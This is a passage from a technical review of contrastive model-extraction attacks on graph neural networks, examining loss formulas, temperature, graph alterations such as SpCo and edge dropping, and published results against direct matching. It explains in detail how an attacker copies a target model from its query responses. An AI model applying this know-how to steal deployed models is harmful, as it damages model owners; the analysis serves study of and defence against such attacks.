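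Training lowers $\mathcal{J}$, so it raises the share. The paper describes training as minimising the positive term, but under the formula that term has to grow. Minimising it would drive the surrogate away from the target.

The loss includes both $\ell_i(t,s)$ and $\ell_i(s,t)$, which have different within-model negatives. The negatives in $\ell_i(t,s)$ compare the surrogate's embeddings of different nodes, so training can spread those embeddings out. The negatives in $\ell_i(s,t)$ compare the target's responses with one another. Because the responses in $R$ are fixed, only the projection head can change these similarities, and the surrogate's encoder cannot. They still affect the encoder's training indirectly, because they enlarge the denominator and so change the weight of the other terms.

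These target-only negatives help keep the projection head $g$ from collapsing. If $g$ turned every input into the same output, all positive pairs would match perfectly and the surrogate would learn nothing. The negative pairs, including those between the target's own responses, raise the loss of that solution. Negative pairs also guard against collapse in self-supervised learning, although *Bayesian Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) notes that there are other ways to keep nodes apart. Collapse is less of a risk in an extraction attack, because the target's responses already differ from node to node and a surrogate with only one output could not match them.

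The projection head expands each node's two numbers to 128 for the loss, but the classification head still works from the original two. The bottleneck that direct matching has with two-dimensional projections therefore remains.

### Three nodes

Suppose a query graph has three nodes, A, B and C. The table works out $\ell_A(t,s)$ for node A at two temperatures.

| Pair | Similarity | Term at $\tau = 1$ | Term at $\tau = 0.1$ |
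|---|---|---|---|
| A in the target, A in the surrogate | 0.9 | 2.46 | 8,103 |
| A in the target, B in the surrogate | 0.2 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| A in the target, C in the surrogate | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| A and B in the surrogate | 0.3 | 1.35 | 20.1 |
| A and C in the surrogate | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 6.94 | 8,132 |

At temperature 1, the positive pair's share is 2.46/6.94, or about 35%, and its logarithm is about −1.04. At temperature 0.1, the share is 99.6% and the logarithm is about −0.004. The embeddings are the same in both cases, but the lower temperature leaves almost no loss to reduce for node A, while the higher one leaves a good deal.

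### How it differs from GRACE and Cont-Steal

The formula closely resembles that of GRACE, the self-supervised method that Zhu, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020). GRACE also sums over two directions and uses the same kinds of negatives. For the within-copy negatives, GRACE compares $x_i$ with $x_k$, while Podhajski and colleagues compare $y_i$ with $y_k$. Once both directions are added, the same similarities appear in both formulas, but in different denominators.

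A larger difference is that every term in GRACE's loss trains the encoder, because neither set of embeddings comes from a fixed target.

Zhu and colleagues prove that GRACE's objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the input features and the embeddings, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. This is a weak reason to expect a better copy of the target. They cite evidence that a tighter bound may not give more useful embeddings, and the theorem is about preserving information in the input, while an attacker wants to reproduce how the target processes that input.

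Cont-Steal is simpler because it has no projection head and compares embeddings in only one direction. It compares the surrogate's embedding of a picture with the target's embeddings and with the surrogate's other embeddings, so every negative pair includes a surrogate embedding.

It is unclear how much the within-surrogate negatives contribute. Sha and colleagues write that removing them lowered agreement with the target from 0.817 to 0.314, but in their results table they label this as removing the cross-model negatives. The label seems more plausible, because the InfoNCE attack in their comparison has no within-surrogate negatives and still reached an agreement of 0.806, against 0.829 for Cont-Steal.

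### Temperature, and the balance between pulling and pushing

Let $p$ be the positive pair's share of the denominator and $q_k$ the share of each negative pair. Differentiating the loss for one node, $-\ell_i$, with respect to the similarities gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\ell_i)}{\partial c_{\text{positive}}} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\ell_i)}{\partial c_k} = \frac{q_k}{\tau}, \qquad \sum_k q_k = 1-p .$$

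The pull on the positive pair has strength $(1-p)/\tau$. At any temperature, the pushes on the negative pairs add up to the strength of this pull. The temperature affects when the pull weakens and which negative pairs receive the push.

Podhajski and colleagues set the temperature to 1. With 1,000 nodes, each node has 999 negative pairs across the models and 999 within one of them. The most favourable case the formula allows is a positive pair with similarity 1 and negative pairs that all have similarity −1. The positive pair's share is then

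$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 1998\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.37\% .$$

No set of embeddings can reach this limit, because 1,000 vectors cannot all point in opposite directions. If the negative pairs have a more realistic similarity of 0, the positive pair's share is about 0.14%. At temperature 0.1, the same similarities would give it a share of 92%.

At temperature 1, the pull on a node never falls below 99.6% of its maximum, however well the surrogate matches the target. The total push is about as strong, but it is spread almost evenly over 1,998 pairs. A pair of identical vectors receives 7.4 times the push of a pair pointing in opposite directions, compared with 485 million times at temperature 0.1.

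Pushing a node away from all the others equally does little to separate particular nodes. It lowers the node's average similarity to the others, which the surrogate can achieve by centring its embeddings around zero. At this setting, the loss is therefore close to plain cosine matching, which trains the surrogate to copy the direction of each response. The contrastive loss also adds some pressure to keep the embeddings spread around the origin.

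Cosine matching can be effective without negative pairs. In later work on image encoders, Wu, Ma and colleagues (*Refine, Discriminate and Align*, 2023) trained surrogates on altered pictures with several losses and averaged the accuracy for each loss over seven tasks. Their contrastive loss, which is similar to Cont-Steal's, used a temperature of 0.07.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Traffic signs | House numbers |
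|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 61.0% | 32.8% | 63.0% |
| Cosine matching, no negatives | 72.5% | 55.5% | 75.9% |
| Contrastive | 72.2% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Contrastive plus matching of length and angle | 73.3% | 62.8% | 73.7% |

Cosine matching and the contrastive loss tied on average, but they did well on different tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that matching fits the attacker's pictures too closely, which helps on tasks with similar pictures, such as the house numbers, and hurts on others, such as the traffic signs. If they are right, negative pairs should help less in the usual experiments on graphs, where the test nodes and the query graph come from the same dataset.

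### What the loss leaves free

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. If the target returns (3, 4) for a node and the surrogate returns (6, 8), their similarity is 1, and a loss computed directly on the embeddings, as in Cont-Steal, would treat the two as a perfect match.

A projection head can turn a difference in length into a difference in direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, but if the head adds (0, 1) to both, they become (1, 1) and (3, 1), and their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.89. The loss that Podhajski and colleagues use can therefore take some account of length, but only as far as the head converts it into direction. This matters most for two-dimensional projections, where two groups of nodes may lie in the same direction from the centre of the plot and differ only in their distance from it.

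Researchers disagree about whether length is worth copying. When Liu and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance in StolenEncoder, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 75–79% to 59–61%, which they attributed to the missing information about length. On the same task, Wu and colleagues found that cosine matching beat squared error by 23 points. The two attacks differ in several other ways, including the target answers they train on and the classifiers they build on the surrogate, so the conflicting results may have little to do with length.

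The surrogate can also differ from the target in any information that the projection head discards. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the head keeps only the first. The difference between a target embedding of (1, 5) and a surrogate embedding of (1, −3) then has no effect on the loss. With long embeddings, the head inevitably discards some information. The largest embeddings in the experiments of Shen and colleagues have 256 numbers, so a single layer with 128 outputs must ignore changes in at least 128 independent directions. Training adjusts the head together with the surrogate, so the head may learn to ignore the features of the target that are hardest for the surrogate to reproduce.

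Discarding features may not matter for theft, or may even help, if those features are irrelevant to the task. The attacker trains a new classification head on the surrogate's embeddings anyway. Discarding features matters more to someone who wants the surrogate's embeddings to be interchangeable with the target's, and it may affect ownership tests that compare embeddings.

Sharing one head between the models limits this freedom. The same weights process the target's responses and the surrogate's embeddings, so the surrogate has to use roughly the same coordinates as the target in the directions that the head keeps. With two separate heads, the surrogate could use quite different coordinates, since each head could translate its own model's embeddings into a common form.

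### When other nodes are not really different

The loss treats every other node as a negative. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the natural choice, and it needs no labels. But many of those nodes are false negatives, meaning they belong to the same class as node $i$ and a good classifier should represent them as similar. In a graph with three equally large classes, a third of all negative pairs are false negatives. In graphs with high homophily, message passing worsens the problem by making the embeddings of these nodes more alike.

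In extraction, unlike in self-supervised learning, the target model supplies an embedding for each node. The positive pair pulls the surrogate's embedding towards this correct position, which counteracts the push from false negatives. Which effect is stronger depends on the temperature and the form of the loss.

Suppose a target puts all nodes of a class at a single point, with three equally large classes 120 degrees apart. One surrogate copies this arrangement exactly. A second surrogate places each node 30 degrees from the point for its class, in directions roughly at right angles to one another. We ignore the projection head and assume many nodes.

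For the exact copy, nodes of the same class receive 69% of the push at temperature 1, although they make up a third of the nodes. At temperature 0.1 they receive nearly all of it. Under Cont-Steal's formula at temperature 0.1, the positive pair's share is about 1.5 times as large for the scattered surrogate as for the exact copy, so training would favour the worse copy. At temperature 1, the share is about 4% larger for the exact copy.

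The two-directional formula of Podhajski and colleagues is safer. In $\ell_i(s,t)$ the within-model negatives come from the target, so scattering the surrogate's embeddings does not reduce those terms. With both directions included, the exact copy has the lower loss at either temperature. The high temperature and the target-only negatives, which make the method less contrastive, therefore also protect it from false negatives.

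Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's embeddings are less evenly spread than those of an encoder trained on pictures alone. A large contrastive term would have spread the surrogate's embeddings too evenly, so they gave that term one-twentieth the weight of their matching term. They could make this adjustment because an attacker can see how the target's embeddings are arranged.

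In other fields, researchers often improve contrastive learning by concentrating on hard negatives, the ones most similar to the item being compared. *Architecture Matters* (2023) reports that the ProGCL study found limited benefits from these techniques on graphs. False negatives are a likely reason, since the nodes most similar to a given node often share its class. A very low temperature has the same weakness because it also makes the loss push away mainly the most similar nodes.

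### Evidence from model compression

Researchers have also used contrastive losses to copy GNNs for a legitimate purpose, knowledge distillation. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", usually because the teacher is too slow or needs too much memory. The developer owns both models and has the true labels, but the training problem is still much like extraction, and researchers have compared the losses on larger and more varied data than in extraction studies.

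Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On Representation Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced a contrastive method called G-CRD. For each node $i$, with student features $f_i^S$ and teacher features $f_i^T$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{h(f_i^S,\,f_i^T)/\tau}}{e^{h(f_i^S,\,f_i^T)/\tau} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{h(f_i^S,\,f_j^T)/\tau}},$$

where $h$ is the cosine similarity after projection. All the negative pairs run between the student and the teacher, so nothing pushes the student's embeddings directly away from one another. The two models have separate projection heads. Each head can be an ordinary small network or a graph layer that also looks at a node's neighbours. The temperature was between 0.05 and 0.1, at least ten times lower than in the extraction attack on graphs.

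Joshi and colleagues compared G-CRD with FitNet, the closest equivalent of direct matching, which uses squared error to match the student's projected features to the teacher's. Both methods also used true labels in training. The table shows the range of G-CRD's lead over FitNet across several teacher-student pairs, using each dataset's own performance measure.

| Data | Measure | G-CRD's lead, in points |
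|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Area under the ROC curve | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 3D scenes | Overlap between predicted and true regions | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| Scientific papers (two large graphs) | Accuracy | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The contrastive loss was consistently better, but only slightly so on the graphs of papers, which most resemble those in the extraction experiments. On those graphs, students that learned from the teacher's class probabilities instead of its embeddings often did better than students trained with G-CRD or FitNet. On one of them, a GraphSAGE student reached 71.4% with probabilities, 71.2% with G-CRD and 70.8% with FitNet. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to homophily, which they think makes the teacher's class probabilities more informative than its embeddings.

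They also measured how closely each student's embeddings resembled the teacher's, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same items. They added each method to training on the teacher's class probabilities.

| Student | Added method | Accuracy | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | FitNet | 71.1% | 0.740 |
| GCN | G-CRD | 71.6% | 0.725 |
| GraphSAGE | FitNet | 71.1% | 0.764 |
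| GraphSAGE | G-CRD | 71.6% | 0.727 |

G-CRD produced more accurate students than FitNet, but FitNet's students had embeddings more similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA. A contrastive loss may therefore suit theft better than reconnaissance. The result shows that accuracy can improve without a closer match to the teacher's embeddings, but it doesn't prove that the contrastive students had lower fidelity, because CKA doesn't compare predicted labels.

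Joshi and colleagues think direct matching fails because a small student lacks the capacity to reproduce a large teacher's features. Their GCN student had 44,000 parameters, while its teacher had 1.4 million. The surrogates of Podhajski and colleagues are much closer in size to their targets. They have two layers, the targets have two or three, and the first layer has 128 units in both. If contrastive training is worthwhile because the student's capacity is limited, an attacker who can train a surrogate as large as the target has less to gain from it.

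## Altering the graph during training

Contrastive extraction changes the training data as well as the loss. The surrogate trains on altered copies of the query graph, but the target model produces only one output per node, from the original graph.

Podhajski and colleagues justify altering the graph during training on the grounds that every query to the target costs money and adds to the risk of detection, while the attacker can run the surrogate on any number of graphs for free. Their surrogates train for 200 passes over the data, so an attacker who alters the graph afresh for each pass can use a single answer from the target for 200 versions of a node.

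### Feature masking and edge dropping

Feature masking replaces some features with zeros, but researchers use the term for different operations. *Graph Augmentation for Cross Graph Domain Generalization* (2025) defines it as zeroing whole columns of the feature table, so that a word disappears from every paper, and uses "feature dropout" for zeroing scattered entries. *BHyGNN+* (2026) zeroes the features of randomly chosen nodes, and *Graph Contrastive Learning for Connectome Classification* (2025) does the same to the features that identify each brain region.

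Podhajski and colleagues mask features with probability 0.5 but don't specify whether they mask each node separately or mask the same features in every node. If a word is masked in only one paper, message passing may still recover it from the paper's neighbours, but it can't recover a word that is masked in every paper. Masking half the features is a large change. A paper with 40 vocabulary words keeps about 20 of them, and the cosine similarity between its original and masked features is about 0.71.

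Edge dropping removes each edge at random with a fixed probability $p$. Jian, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Spectral Augmentation for Contrast-based Graph Self-Supervised Learning*, write it as

$$A' = A \odot M .$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Each entry of $M$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

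The extraction attack uses $p = 0.1$, so a node with three edges keeps all of them 73% of the time, and a node with one edge loses its only neighbour 10% of the time. Citeseer's nodes average fewer than three neighbours, so feature masking probably changes a typical node in such a graph far more than edge dropping does.

### Frequencies on a graph

The third alteration adjusts the weights of edges according to the graph's spectrum. It comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning from the Perspective of Graph Spectrum*, a different group from the one behind StolenEncoder. They start from the normalised Laplacian,

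$$\hat{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has each node's number of edges, $d_v$, on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix act as frequencies. Each one belongs to a pattern that assigns a number $f_v$ to every node, and it equals

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{\text{edges } uv} (f_u - f_v)^2}{\sum_v d_v f_v^2} .$$

An eigenvalue of 0 means that connected nodes have the same value. The eigenvalue rises as connected nodes differ more, up to 2. The citation example from the first section, in which paper B links to A and C, is a three-node path with three such patterns.

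| Values at A, B, C | Sum over edges | Sum over nodes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Adding an edge between A and C would turn the path into a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The largest eigenvalue is lower because no pattern can change sign along all three edges of a triangle.

In a graph with high homophily, the class labels form a mostly low-frequency pattern, since connected nodes tend to share them. Liu and colleagues therefore want the encoder to learn low frequencies. Contrastive training favours whatever two versions of a graph have in common, so they propose that the versions should differ more in their high frequencies than in their low ones. If $\delta(\lambda)$ is the size of the difference between the two versions in the strength of frequency $\lambda$, the condition is

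$$\delta(\lambda_{\text{high}}) > \delta(\lambda_{\text{low}})$$

for every high frequency between 1 and 2 and every low frequency between 0 and 1. Read literally, this fails for any graph that has 1 as a frequency, because 1 is in both ranges. If 1 counts as high, the path and the triangle satisfy the condition. Their lowest frequencies are equal, and the other two differ by 0.5.

The supporting theorem is a bound on the score that training tries to raise,

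$$\mathcal{L} \le \frac{1+N}{2}\sum_i \theta_i\big[2 - (\lambda_i - \gamma_i)^2\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the strengths of the $i$-th frequency in the two versions, and $\theta_i$ is the weight that training puts on that frequency. The bound is highest when the weight goes to frequencies that the versions share. But a loose bound would leave the weights almost free, and the proof simplifies the encoder by removing its non-linear function. It also concerns ordinary contrastive learning, where one encoder processes both versions and adapts to them. In an extraction attack, the target processes one version and never changes.

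*Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) also discusses this theorem. It notes that narrowing the gaps in the spectrum can keep nodes' embeddings from becoming too alike, but warns that a falling $\theta_i$ is a sign that the alteration has gone too far.

To test the rule, Liu and colleagues contrasted Cora's graph with nine existing kinds of altered graph. The three that fitted the rule best scored 46% to 58%, and the other six scored 30% to 42%. Those three also replace the edges with measures of how closely any two nodes are connected, even if they are several steps apart. The encoder in this test had only one layer, so access to more distant nodes could explain much of the difference.

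### How the method computes the altered graph

Finding an altered graph that satisfies the rule could require computing every eigenvalue again and again, which is slow for a large graph. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a method called SpCo. It adds a correction to the adjacency matrix,

$$A' = A + \eta\, S * (\Delta_+ - \Delta_-),$$

in which $\Delta_+$ raises the weights of some edges and $\Delta_-$ lowers others. The mask $S$ limits where changes may occur, for example to pairs that already share an edge, $\eta$ sets their size, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry.

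SpCo looks for a $\Delta_+$ that resembles the Laplacian, because the Laplacian acts most strongly on high frequencies. If the correction were exactly 0.1 times the normalised Laplacian, it would shift the path's frequencies of 0, 1 and 2 by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A second term in the objective, the entropy, spreads the correction over many edges, and a constraint ties its row and column sums to the number of edges that each node has. The approximate solution is

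$$\Delta_+ = \text{diag}(u)\,\exp\!\big(2\langle C, \Delta_+'\rangle\, C/\varepsilon\big)\,\text{diag}(v), \qquad C = \Theta L .$$

Here $L = D - A$ is the unnormalised Laplacian, $\Theta$ is a learned scalar, $\Delta_+'$ is the previous correction, and $\varepsilon$ is the weight of the entropy term. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results, and the exponential applies to each entry separately. The vectors $u$ and $v$ come from Sinkhorn's iteration, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until their sums are close to the required values. The formula for $\Delta_-$ is the same with a minus sign in the exponent.

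Podhajski and colleagues run three rounds of this rescaling, with $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and then apply feature masking and edge dropping. Liu and colleagues had found that performance depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, but Podhajski and colleagues list a single value of it for six graphs, four of which were not in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The original gains were also small. Liu and colleagues added SpCo to three self-supervised methods on five graphs. Accuracy rose in all fifteen comparisons, but by no more than 1.2 points in thirteen of them. For GRACE, the method closest to contrastive extraction, the gains were between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

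Jian and colleagues doubt that the spectrum has much to do with such gains. They point out that different groups have reported improvements from contradictory rules. SpCo is designed to preserve low frequencies, while a rival method, SPAN, is designed to change the spectrum as much as possible, at whatever frequencies. In their own experiments with four self-supervised frameworks, random edge dropping matched or beat spectral methods at classifying nodes and took much less computation. When they changed edges at random and then deliberately altered the spectra of the resulting graphs, performance did not fall.

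Their explanation is that the best encoders in these experiments usually have only one or two layers, so they use information only from a node's close neighbourhood, while the spectrum is a property of the whole graph. They also calculate that, with typical settings, the contrastive loss of a one-layer network must lie between 4.80 and 5.45 whichever edges are changed. A narrow range of losses doesn't prove that the embeddings are equally useful, so the experiments are better evidence. Since the surrogates in the extraction study have two layers, the spectral step may offer little benefit over changing edges at random.

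### Does the target ignore the changes?

Podhajski and colleagues reuse the target's answers when training the surrogate on altered graphs. They assume that the target responds similarly to a node and its altered version, and call this a "basic but essential fact". They reason that a good surrogate should do the same, and that training on altered graphs teaches it to do so and so extracts more from each answer. They do not report how much the target's answers change when the graph is altered, although they trained the targets themselves and could have tested this.

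The assumption would be natural for a target trained contrastively, because contrastive training rewards similar embeddings for altered copies of the same node. Most of the attacks on image encoders had such targets, and StolenEncoder did as well with reused outputs as with fresh ones. The GNN targets in the extraction study were instead trained on labels, with a cross-entropy loss that never compares a node with an altered version of itself.

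Those targets may still have learned to tolerate some missing edges and masked features. Each layer processed a random sample of a node's neighbours, usually ten, which exposed the targets to missing edges. But sampling normally leaves nothing out when a node has fewer than ten neighbours. The GraphSAGE targets also used dropout, which sets half of the numbers in a layer to zero at random during training and could prepare them for masked features. Podhajski and colleagues list no dropout for their GIN and GAT targets. If the attack depended on the target's tolerance, GraphSAGE targets should show the largest improvements over direct matching, but the largest improvements came with GIN.

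Whether the target's output stays the same after an alteration also depends on the type of output. A node's predicted class may stay the same even when its embedding changes considerably. Assuming that the output stays the same hardly makes sense for two-dimensional projections, because t-SNE positions all the nodes together and can produce a different layout when rerun on the same embeddings.

Satisfying the spectral rule doesn't guarantee similar answers either. In the citation example, the simple averaging layer gives A, B and C the vectors (3, 3), (2, 6) and (0, 9). In the triangle, each paper is a neighbour of the other two, so all three get the vector (2, 6). A surrogate with that design can't reproduce three different answers from identical vectors. SpCo makes gentler changes, and it wouldn't add the edge that completes the triangle if its mask allowed changes only to existing edges.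 But the rule depends only on the edges, while a target's answers also depend on node features.

Molecules are a counterexample. Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, leaving out the hydrogen atoms. In this form, aspirin has 13 edges. Dropping each edge with probability 0.1 would leave the molecule intact only about a quarter of the time, and cutting one specific bond would leave a fragment and salicylic acid, which is used to treat warts. A model of drug effects should predict different effects for aspirin and salicylic acid. Podhajski and colleagues mention drug interactions as a field where attackers could easily find suitable graphs, but none of their six datasets contains molecules. However, they limit their method to target models that produce outputs for individual nodes, and suggest choosing different alterations for other tasks.

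Randomly dropping edges is safer on graphs with high homophily, where neighbours are alike, than on graphs with low homophily. Suppose a target averages one feature over a node's four neighbours. If all four have the value 1, the average remains 1 after losing any one of them. If two have the value 1 and two have 0, losing one neighbour moves the average from 0.5 to either 0.33 or 0.67. The spectral rule is also harder to defend on graphs with low homophily. Connected nodes there tend to have different labels, so the labels resemble the path's 1, −1, 1 pattern, which has the highest frequency, and SpCo trains an encoder to ignore high-frequency information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on graphs with high homophily and that high frequencies are more useful on other graphs.

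How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to steal the model can benefit from training on altered graphs even if the alterations would have changed the target's outputs, as long as the true classes stay the same. The surrogate may then handle missing data better than the target does. But an attacker who plans to fool the target by adding or removing edges needs the surrogate to copy the target's sensitivity to edges, and this training teaches the surrogate to suppress it.

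### The comparison nobody reported

Podhajski and colleagues write that their alterations boost the effect of contrastive learning, but neither the paper nor its appendices contain an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the alterations would require at least four surrogates trained on the same answers, and the study reports only two of them.

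| | Original graph | Altered graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Reported | Not reported |
| Contrastive loss | Not reported | Reported |

The gap between the two reported surrogates also includes the effect of the projection head, and separating the effect of the spectral step from that of plain masking and dropping would require further runs. These runs would take few resources because they need no new queries.

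Sha and colleagues trained image encoders by direct matching and by contrastive training, each with and without altered images. Either contrastive training or altered images alone produced most of the improvement. Direct matching on altered graphs may therefore recover much of the advantage of contrastive extraction. But the result may not carry over to graphs, because cropping or recolouring a photograph rarely changes what it shows, while deleting an edge can change what a node represents.

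*EdgeMask-DG* (2026) studies how to train a GNN on some graphs for use on others. Its method first adds edges between similar nodes, then learns a mask that removes unhelpful edges. A two-by-two experiment tested each step with and without the other. Adding edges helped more than masking, and the combination worked best. An extraction study with the same design could show whether the contrastive loss and the altered graphs also strengthen each other.

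### Choosing which edges to change

Random edge dropping may not be the best choice when some edges are more informative than others. *Graph Augmentation for Cross Graph Domain Generalization* compared several alterations for models that classify papers in graphs they did not train on. Dropping the lowest-weight edges gave better results than random edge dropping, random edge adding, feature masking or feature dropout in all three tests. Those models trained on true labels, so the result may not carry over to a surrogate that trains on a target model's outputs.

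*BHyGNN+* deals with hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes, and specifically with those that have low homophily, meaning that connected nodes often differ. It still masks features and removes connections, on the assumption that doing so to some of the nodes preserves the overall meaning. Unlike earlier methods, it never adds a node to an edge, because a random addition would probably introduce noise. A graph with low homophily can therefore still be altered, but the low homophily affects which alterations are sensible.

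*Homophily-aware Heterogeneous Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a way to favour informative edges without calculating a weight for each. It concerns graphs with several types of node, such as papers and their authors. Two papers count as connected if they share an author, and the study found that papers with more authors in common are more likely to belong to the same class. Its method deletes links between papers and authors instead of links between papers. If it deletes each link with probability $p$, a connection through one author breaks with probability $2p - p^2$. Two papers with $n$ authors in common therefore stay connected with probability

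$$1 - (2p - p^2)^n .$$

Edge dropping as Podhajski and colleagues use it removes every connection with the same 10% probability. In ACM, one of the graphs in the extraction experiments, edges join papers that share an author. An attacker could instead remove each link between a paper and an author with probability $p$, and keep an edge only if the two papers still share an author. At $p = 0.1$, the probability that an edge survives is 81% for papers that share one author, 96% for two and 99% for three. Weaker connections are more likely to disappear, which raises the homophily of the altered graph. The attacker would need the author lists as well as the finished graph.

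## How contrastive and direct training compare in experiments

Podhajski and colleagues compared contrastive extraction with direct matching in the 2024 paper that introduced the contrastive method. This appears to be the only full comparison of the two methods on graphs. They used GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE as both targets and surrogates, on six graphs: DBLP, PubMed, Citeseer, Coauthor Physics, ACM and Amazon Photo. The targets returned class probabilities, two-dimensional projections or embeddings. The attacker either knew the edges of the query graph (Type I) or had to infer them (Type II). These choices give 324 comparisons.

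Podhajski and colleagues kept the split of 20% of nodes for the target model, 30% for the query graph and 50% for testing, and averaged results over three different random splits. They reran direct matching on the same splits, which removed the original code's overlap between test nodes and other nodes.

The two surrogates differ only in how the attacker trains the encoder, which covers the loss, the projection head and the altered graphs together.

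The contrastive surrogate was more accurate than the direct one in 221 of the 324 comparisons, but it had higher fidelity in only 131. The abstract claims superior accuracy and fidelity "across all benchmarks". The accuracy results only partly support this claim, and the fidelity results contradict it.

### Most of the gains come from one kind of target

The advantage of contrastive training depends heavily on the target model. The table shows how much accuracy and fidelity changed, in percentage points, when contrastive training replaced direct matching in Type I attacks. Each value is an average over the six graphs and three surrogates.

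| Target | Response | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Probabilities | +6.5 | +5.5 |
| | Projection | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| | Embedding | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| GAT | Probabilities | +0.3 | −2.5 |
| | Projection | +4.7 | +4.4 |
| | Embedding | +0.4 | −3.2 |
| GraphSAGE | Probabilities | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| | Projection | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| | Embedding | −0.2 | −3.0 |

With a GIN target, contrastive training improved both accuracy and fidelity for every kind of response. With GAT and GraphSAGE targets, it clearly helped only when the response was a projection. For probabilities and embeddings, accuracy barely changed and fidelity fell. Across both types of attack, the contrastive surrogate had higher fidelity than the directly trained one in 73 of 108 comparisons with GIN targets, 34 with GAT and 24 with GraphSAGE.

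The attack tables in Podhajski and colleagues' conference paper cover only the GIN target. The results for GAT and GraphSAGE are in a supplement, and the main text describes them as showing similar patterns.

Individual cases vary far more than the averages. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for direct matching and the second for contrastive extraction.

| Target, graph and response | Surrogate | Edges | Accuracy | Fidelity |
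|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, ACM, probabilities | GIN | Known | 0.733 → 0.895 | 0.759 → 0.913 |
| GIN, Amazon Photo, embeddings | GraphSAGE | Inferred | 0.525 → 0.893 | 0.473 → 0.811 |
| GraphSAGE, Coauthor Physics, projections | GIN | Inferred | 0.731 → 0.907 | 0.743 → 0.924 |
| GIN, PubMed, embeddings | GIN | Known | 0.853 → 0.863 | 0.910 → 0.888 |
| GAT, PubMed, embeddings | GIN | Known | 0.843 → 0.854 | 0.915 → 0.871 |
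| GAT, DBLP, embeddings | GIN | Known | 0.759 → 0.764 | 0.846 → 0.793 |
| GAT, Citeseer, embeddings | GIN | Known | 0.825 → 0.819 | 0.903 → 0.842 |
| GAT, Coauthor Physics, projections | GAT | Inferred | 0.859 → 0.673 | 0.937 → 0.684 |

Much of the 16-point gain from contrastive training on ACM comes from an unusually poor result for direct matching, so the gain is weaker evidence for contrastive training than it appears. Direct matching reached 0.898 on the same graph, with the same kind of surrogate and response, when the target was a GAT or a GraphSAGE model instead of a GIN. With the GIN target, it reached 0.905 when the attacker had to infer the edges, which should have made the task harder. The contrastive surrogate scored between 0.888 and 0.907 in all of these cases.

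The headline gain of 36.8 points, from a Type II attack on Amazon Photo, has a similar explanation. When the attacker knew the real edges, direct matching scored 0.877 and contrastive extraction 0.893, a gap of 1.6 points. Using inferred edges instead lowered the direct surrogate's score by 35 points but did not lower the contrastive surrogate's.

These cases suggest that contrastive training is valuable mainly because it often works where direct matching fails. Its accuracy is seldom higher than what direct matching can reach under some other conditions. Contrastive training would therefore be useful to an attacker who does not know the target's design and cannot tell in advance whether direct matching will fail.

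It is unclear why direct matching should struggle with GIN targets. One possible explanation is embedding length. A GIN adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, so nodes with many neighbours can have much longer embeddings than nodes with few. Differences in length would then make up much of a loss based on straight-line distance, but would largely not affect cosine similarity. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on GraphCLIP by scaling every embedding to length one, and the same step might have improved the baseline here. But this explanation does not fit the ACM case, where the target returned probabilities, which always add up to one.

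### Projections

Contrastive training outperformed direct training most consistently with two-dimensional projections. It produced the more accurate surrogate in 85 of 108 comparisons with projections, 70 with probabilities and 66 with embeddings. It produced the surrogate with higher fidelity in 64 comparisons with projections, 29 with probabilities and 38 with embeddings.

This supports the idea that a loss based on relations between nodes suits scatter plots, whose exact coordinates mean little. It also suggests that reusing a t-SNE layout for altered graphs doesn't do serious harm, at least when the attacker knows the edges.

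The results vary widely, though. When the attacker had to infer the edges of Coauthor Physics, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 17.6 points to a loss of 18.6, depending on the target and surrogate. Even when contrastive training improves a surrogate trained on projections, the surrogate is often still poor. With a GIN target on Amazon Photo and known edges, the three contrastive surrogates scored between 0.524 and 0.635, while those trained on embeddings scored between 0.893 and 0.919.

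### More accurate but less faithful

On PubMed, with a GIN target that returned embeddings, a GIN surrogate trained contrastively had higher accuracy than one trained directly (0.863 versus 0.853) but lower fidelity (0.888 versus 0.910). The contrastive surrogate is therefore better for theft, which depends on accuracy, and the direct one is better for reconnaissance, which depends on fidelity.

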